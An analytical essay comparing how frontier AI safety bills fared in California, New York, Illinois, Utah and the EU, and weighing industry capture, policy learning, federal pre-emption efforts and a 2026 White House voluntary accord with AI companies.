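- The Trump administration had taken office and opposed this kind of regulation.
- More developers had published safety frameworks, and several had just signed the EU's Code of Practice, so SB 53 asked for less that was new.
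- OpenAI, Google and Meta had publicly opposed SB 1047. The official list of SB 53's opponents contained eight business groups and no individual developer.
- Models had become more capable.

We can't tell from these two bills whether Newsom would have signed SB 1047 in 2025 or SB 53 in 2024. The circumstances also shaped the text of SB 53, since Wiener wrote it to fit the report that Newsom had commissioned.

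### What the pair can rule out

Newsom's main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But SB 53 also covers only the largest models, places its main duties on only the richest companies, and applies regardless of how customers use a system. If these objections had decided the veto, we would expect him to have vetoed SB 53 too, so this explanation fails a hoop test.

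Newsom's other objection in 2024 was that rules should rest on empirical evidence. This objection fits his two decisions better, because the expert report came out after the 2024 veto and before he signed SB-53 in 2025. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) calls the report a "roadmap" and also justifies a state law by the lack of a federal one. In 2024 he had pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing. Both reasons for signing are plausible, but a governor who mainly wanted a milder bill could have given the same ones.

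Structural power alone can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. In his veto message, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) repeats the figure, so the state's dependence on the industry had apparently not changed. That dependence could still have mattered in combination with the content of the bills, because a governor who fears losing an industry can safely sign a law that requires little of it. Structural power depends on what officials fear, so it could have influenced the veto even if Wiener was right that companies couldn't have avoided SB 1047 by moving away, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in California.

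Lobbying against frontier AI bills seems to have worked in 2024 but not in 2025, although the 2025 defeat was a small one. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies put millions into a last-minute campaign against SB 53. By then, the bill no longer contained the duties that would have cost them most, possibly because of earlier lobbying.

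A simple version of Culpepper's claim, that business tends to win when the public pays little attention, predicts the opposite of what happened to SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 attracted far more attention, with Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Nancy Pelosi all taking sides, yet business won. Culpepper's theory can partly explain this, because attention from celebrities and engineers isn't the same as voters caring, and few Californians were likely to choose a governor over the bill. The quieter debate over SB 53 in 2025 also produced a text that most companies could accept. But the theory can't be tested if every well-publicized defeat for regulation can be explained by saying that voters didn't care. Testing it requires cases in which voters' interest can be measured separately.

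### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act became milder in much the same way. The original bill required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers, and an earlier version barred developers from deploying high-risk models. According to CSIS, none of these provisions survived, and industry had fiercely opposed the evaluation requirement. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, as New York governors can do. Few voters follow negotiations over such amendments, so they are well suited to quiet politics.

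The changes to RAISE weren't all favourable to industry. Legislators added loss of control to the risks the bill covers and lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50, as California had done. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which the final version of California's SB 53 became the standard that other states copied.

Illinois departed from that standard. SB 315, which legislators approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation, a provision that legislators in California and New York had removed. Evaluators can also face penalties if they don't meet their own duties. SB 315 has no shutdown duty and is lighter than SB 1047, but its approval means the claim that only light laws pass is too strong.

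One possible reason is timing. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, even the White House briefly considered reviewing models before release, according to CSIS. OpenAI also supported SB 315 that June. Developers may also have had less structural power in Illinois, which has few of them to lose. But that isn't enough to pass a law, since Michigan also has few and its bill with a similar duty was far from approval in June.

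Bills that ask little of AI companies can also fail. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. These are nearly the same duties as in SB 53, but Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back. Illinois shows that a bill doesn't always have to ask for little to pass.

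### How the EU's duties survived

The EU's binding duties on general-purpose models survived opposition from France, Germany and Italy in 2023 because the European Parliament, which also had to agree to the AI Act, wanted them. The three governments could still weaken the text.

The duties that survived were also fairly modest. European legislators never considered a compulsory shutdown capability or duties on companies that supply computing power. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. California's legislature passed a stricter bill than European legislators would have considered, so the contrast between strict Europe and permissive America is misleading here.

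The drafting of the Code of Practice attracted less public attention than the Act, so Culpepper's theory would predict that companies did better with the Code, and they partly did. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, write that drafters weakened the Code at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. But the Code kept outside evaluation, with exceptions, despite industry complaints that this went beyond the Act. When the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk uses in 2026, it left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

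### The comparison of nine frameworks

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law. All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks.

| State bill | Outcome by June 2026 | Outside evaluation | Shutdown duty |
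|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Required | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Law | Disclosure only | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Disclosure only | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved | Required | No |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending | Required | No |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Pending | Disclosure only | No |

CSIS concludes that bills with heavy requirements failed and those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. This is broadly right, but the sample contains only one bill that had definitely failed. The provisions dropped from other bills are better evidence. Legislators or governors removed audit requirements in two states and a ban on risky releases in New York, and no bill after SB 1047 included a shutdown requirement.

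Anthropic's proposal is also an odd measure of industry practice. CSIS chose it over existing company frameworks because Anthropic published it during the debates on the state bills and wrote it to influence them. A law may therefore resemble the proposal because Anthropic influenced legislators, or because they influenced Anthropic, rather than because the law matches ordinary practice. However, CSIS also cites Oxford research that found that several companies' public frameworks matched much of the EU's Code.

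### If practice shapes law

The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, and its allies told legislators that the bill's duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They were trying to make the bill look easy to comply with, so they may have exaggerated, but the pledges companies made in Seoul in 2024 partly support their claim.

This creates a problem of reverse causation, where the supposed effect helps to produce the supposed cause. Suppose two states each have five developers. In the first, four already publish safety frameworks, so legislators find it easy to require them, and the fifth developer then complies. In the second, only one developer publishes a framework, the other four resist a similar bill, and it fails. Someone who compares the states afterwards will find five developers publishing in the first and one in the second, and might credit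 the law with all four extra frameworks when it produced only one.

A match between law and practice is therefore poor evidence that the law works. Better evidence comes from companies that lagged behind, or from practices that companies wanted to abandon. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause, which no American statute required them to keep. All four kept publishing frameworks, which SB 53 does require. We would expect this if the law protected the practice, but publishing is also much less of a burden than stopping work, so they might have continued anyway.

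### Capture or learning

Birhane and colleagues see industry influence on AI law as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of corporate capture, from bribery and lobbying to hyping a technology, and recorded 249 instances in 100 news articles, each read by two researchers. The most common justification, in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

The count includes attempts at lobbying whether or not they succeeded, so it doesn't measure how much influence companies had over any law. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and doesn't measure the extent of capture or its causes. The readers also often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then agreed on a final set through discussion.

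The lobbying figures also depend on how the researchers found the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the team's own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters. That search covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, and did not cover either the veto of SB 1047 or the signing of SB 53.

Some individual cases are still worrying. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a Mistral shareholder and adviser. Lawmakers who hear mostly from companies may also adopt the companies' view of a problem without any improper pressure. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in a series of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. But those hearings didn't produce a federal law on frontier AI, so they are better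 evidence that the industry had access to lawmakers than that it controlled them.

CSIS describes a more benign process, coevolution, in which governments and companies learn from each other. Governments lack experience with a new technology, so copying the best companies' practices can be sensible. Like Yoshua Bengio, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both sides of the Atlantic, helping to write California's expert report and the EU's Code.

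The changes to the bills support both the view that legislators were learning and the view that industry had captured the process. Legislators lowered the number of deaths that counted as a catastrophe and added loss of control, which doesn't look like capture, but these changes placed little burden on companies. The provisions they removed would have given outsiders access to a company's work or restricted what it could release. Learning could explain why California's legislators delayed audits until 2030, since few qualified auditors existed. It explains less well why they dropped the audits altogether within two months, especially as the expert report had recommended outside assessments.

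Industry pressure probably weakened these laws. By Wei and colleagues' definition, this counts as capture only if the public ended up worse off. If a strict bill would have been vetoed, a weaker one that passed could still leave the public better off than no law. Cuts are easier to criticise when they don't seem to have helped a bill pass. CSIS calls whistleblower protections effective and low-cost, and regards their removal from RAISE as a missed opportunity.

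### Federal pre-emption

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override, or pre-empt, them. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* describes a second failed attempt to attach pre-emption to an unrelated bill, and a plan to try again with a package on children's online safety.

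These defeats fit Culpepper's claim better than the two Californian cases do. Supporters put pre-emption into bills about other things, where it might have passed with little notice, and lost after it became controversial. But politicians also attach measures to popular or essential bills just to get votes, so secrecy may not have been the aim. State officials also had their own reason to resist, since pre-emption would have taken away their power.

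The administration then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered onerous (Mondaq, *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national law and said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

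An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the pressure may still have helped weaken Colorado's AI Act. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and the state replaced it with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, licensed auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These duties were much stricter than California's, which suggests that supporters of a single national rule had to make larger concessions than before. Both the audits and the broadest limits on states would have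 expired after three years.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Since the November elections, Trahan has wanted it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

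The Democrats will control both houses from January, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. If Culpepper is right, companies should find it harder to get a weak law in 2027 than they would have in 2025. But many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity prices rather than dangerous models. The Democrats will also have only 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. As of early December, Congress had enacted neither pre-emption nor a federal safety law.

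### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

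Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor and setting an easy test.

The companies did agree to some deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to set up the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, but not to judge the quality of its audit.

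The industry had opposed compulsory outside evaluation in New York, and California had dropped its audit duty only a year before the accord. Perhaps the companies objected mainly to audits that a state could enforce. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had also made a refusal harder to defend, and a voluntary promise weeks before an election might have helped to prevent a law. However, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps". If Congress does that in 2027, it will again require something that the largest companies have already promised to do.

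The accord also makes it harder to tell whether Illinois's law works. No developer in the AI Safety Index had outside checks on its internal safety evaluations in the summer of 2026, so if developers had added them under SB 315, that would have been fairly strong evidence that the law worked. But five of those developers have now promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, whatever Illinois requires. xAI would be the most useful one to watch, because it had the weakest safety practices of the five and is the least likely to have hired auditors unprompted.
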